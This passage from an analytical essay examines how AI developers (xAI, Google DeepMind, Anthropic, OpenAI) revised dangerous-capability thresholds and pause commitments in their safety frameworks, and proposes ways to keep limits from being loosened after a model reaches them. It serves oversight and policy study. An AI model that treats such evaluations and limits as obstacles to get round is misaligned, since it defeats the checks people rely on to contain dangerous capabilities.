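Developers can't always do this, because a provider may withdraw an old model, or new models may solve the old test every time. They should at least number each version of the threat model and label every result with that number. They should also avoid changing the actor, the test and the limit all at once, since nobody could then tell which change had altered the conclusion. Developers who release open weights have a further reason to keep the old version of the threat model, since they may have to reassess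 the released model years later against new tools and attackers.

### Revisions so far

xAI's framework is the clearest warning. A draft from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework in August left them out. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. The order of events doesn't prove that Grok 4's results were the reason, but SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't rule it out.

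Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, is harder to judge because it added a level for harmful manipulation but also merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed some specific descriptions of chemical and biological capabilities. For AI that speeds up AI research, the second version gave the example of doubling the rate of progress from 2020–2024, whereas the third refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

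That change could matter a great deal. If progress ran at a rate of 1 in 2020–2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.2 now, it is more than twice as fast as in 2020–2024 but only about 1.5 times as fast as last year. If "historical" comes to include recent years, the limit rises as progress speeds up. The new wording may have been meant to avoid false precision, but SaferAI found no clear justification for this change either. The EU's code asks signatories to attach a changelog to each update, explaining how and why they changed the framework, which would help with cases like this.

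Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate. SaferAI notes that Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the new version. One argument for more flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, because staff who know that a certain result would halt the company have a strong reason to interpret the evidence differently. This is a serious argument, but removing the commitment also removes much of the pressure to have safeguards ready. Because the change concerned how Anthropic would respond to a danger, its justification depends less on evidence about the danger than on what competitors would do if Anthropic paused.

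In 2025, OpenAI changed which dangers its framework covers. An earlier version had described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones. SaferAI found no such process in the 2025 framework, and gave OpenAI 0% for identifying unknown risks before release. The Hugging Face incident in 2026 came from a combination of dangers that the framework didn't describe as a threat, so OpenAI had good reason to announce a rewrite that August.

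The timing of the rewrite is awkward, though, because OpenAI had said earlier that month that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI could reassure outsiders by rating Astra under both the old and new definitions. If Astra is Critical under the old definition but only High under the new one, OpenAI should explain what it has learned about attacks or defences that justifies the difference.

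### Updating a limit or moving it out of the way

Developers need to be able to change a limit after a model reaches it, because that is often when they look at it most carefully. Suppose the limit on the simulated network is 60%, a new model scores 65%, and the evaluators then discover that one machine displayed its password to anyone who connected. They would be right to fix the network and repeat the test, and the fix would lower older models' scores too. But if they argue that the network is too easy because it has no defenders, they are relying on something they already knew when they set the limit and should have taken into account then.

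A limit can also change without anyone editing the framework. If the limit is "meaningful uplift" and the framework doesn't define "meaningful", staff can interpret it more loosely for each new model. Murray and colleagues cite a firmer limit from aviation, the US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No developer in SaferAI's rating expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. AI developers lack aviation's data, so their numbers would be much less certain, but anyone could see when a number changed.

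Some developers reserve the right to relax their standards if competitors don't match them. Anthropic's version 2.2, for example, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Publishing such a condition in advance is better than inventing it afterwards, and a developer that keeps strict standards alone may not reduce the total risk by much. But if every framework has this clause, one careless company can give all the others permission to relax their standards.

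Reviewers can also check whether past changes tended to tighten or loosen limits. If evidence were equally likely to do either, then in a set of ten revisions, nine or more would loosen a limit only about 1% of the time. Reviewers can't use SaferAI's list of changes at Google DeepMind for this count because it includes only changes that lowered the company's scores and leaves out additions such as the manipulation level.

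A developer could avoid much of this suspicion by holding the AI model that prompted a revision to the old limit and applying a looser limit only to later models. Stricter limits can apply immediately. This rule would need an exception for tests that turn out to be broken, and someone outside the release team should approve each exception.
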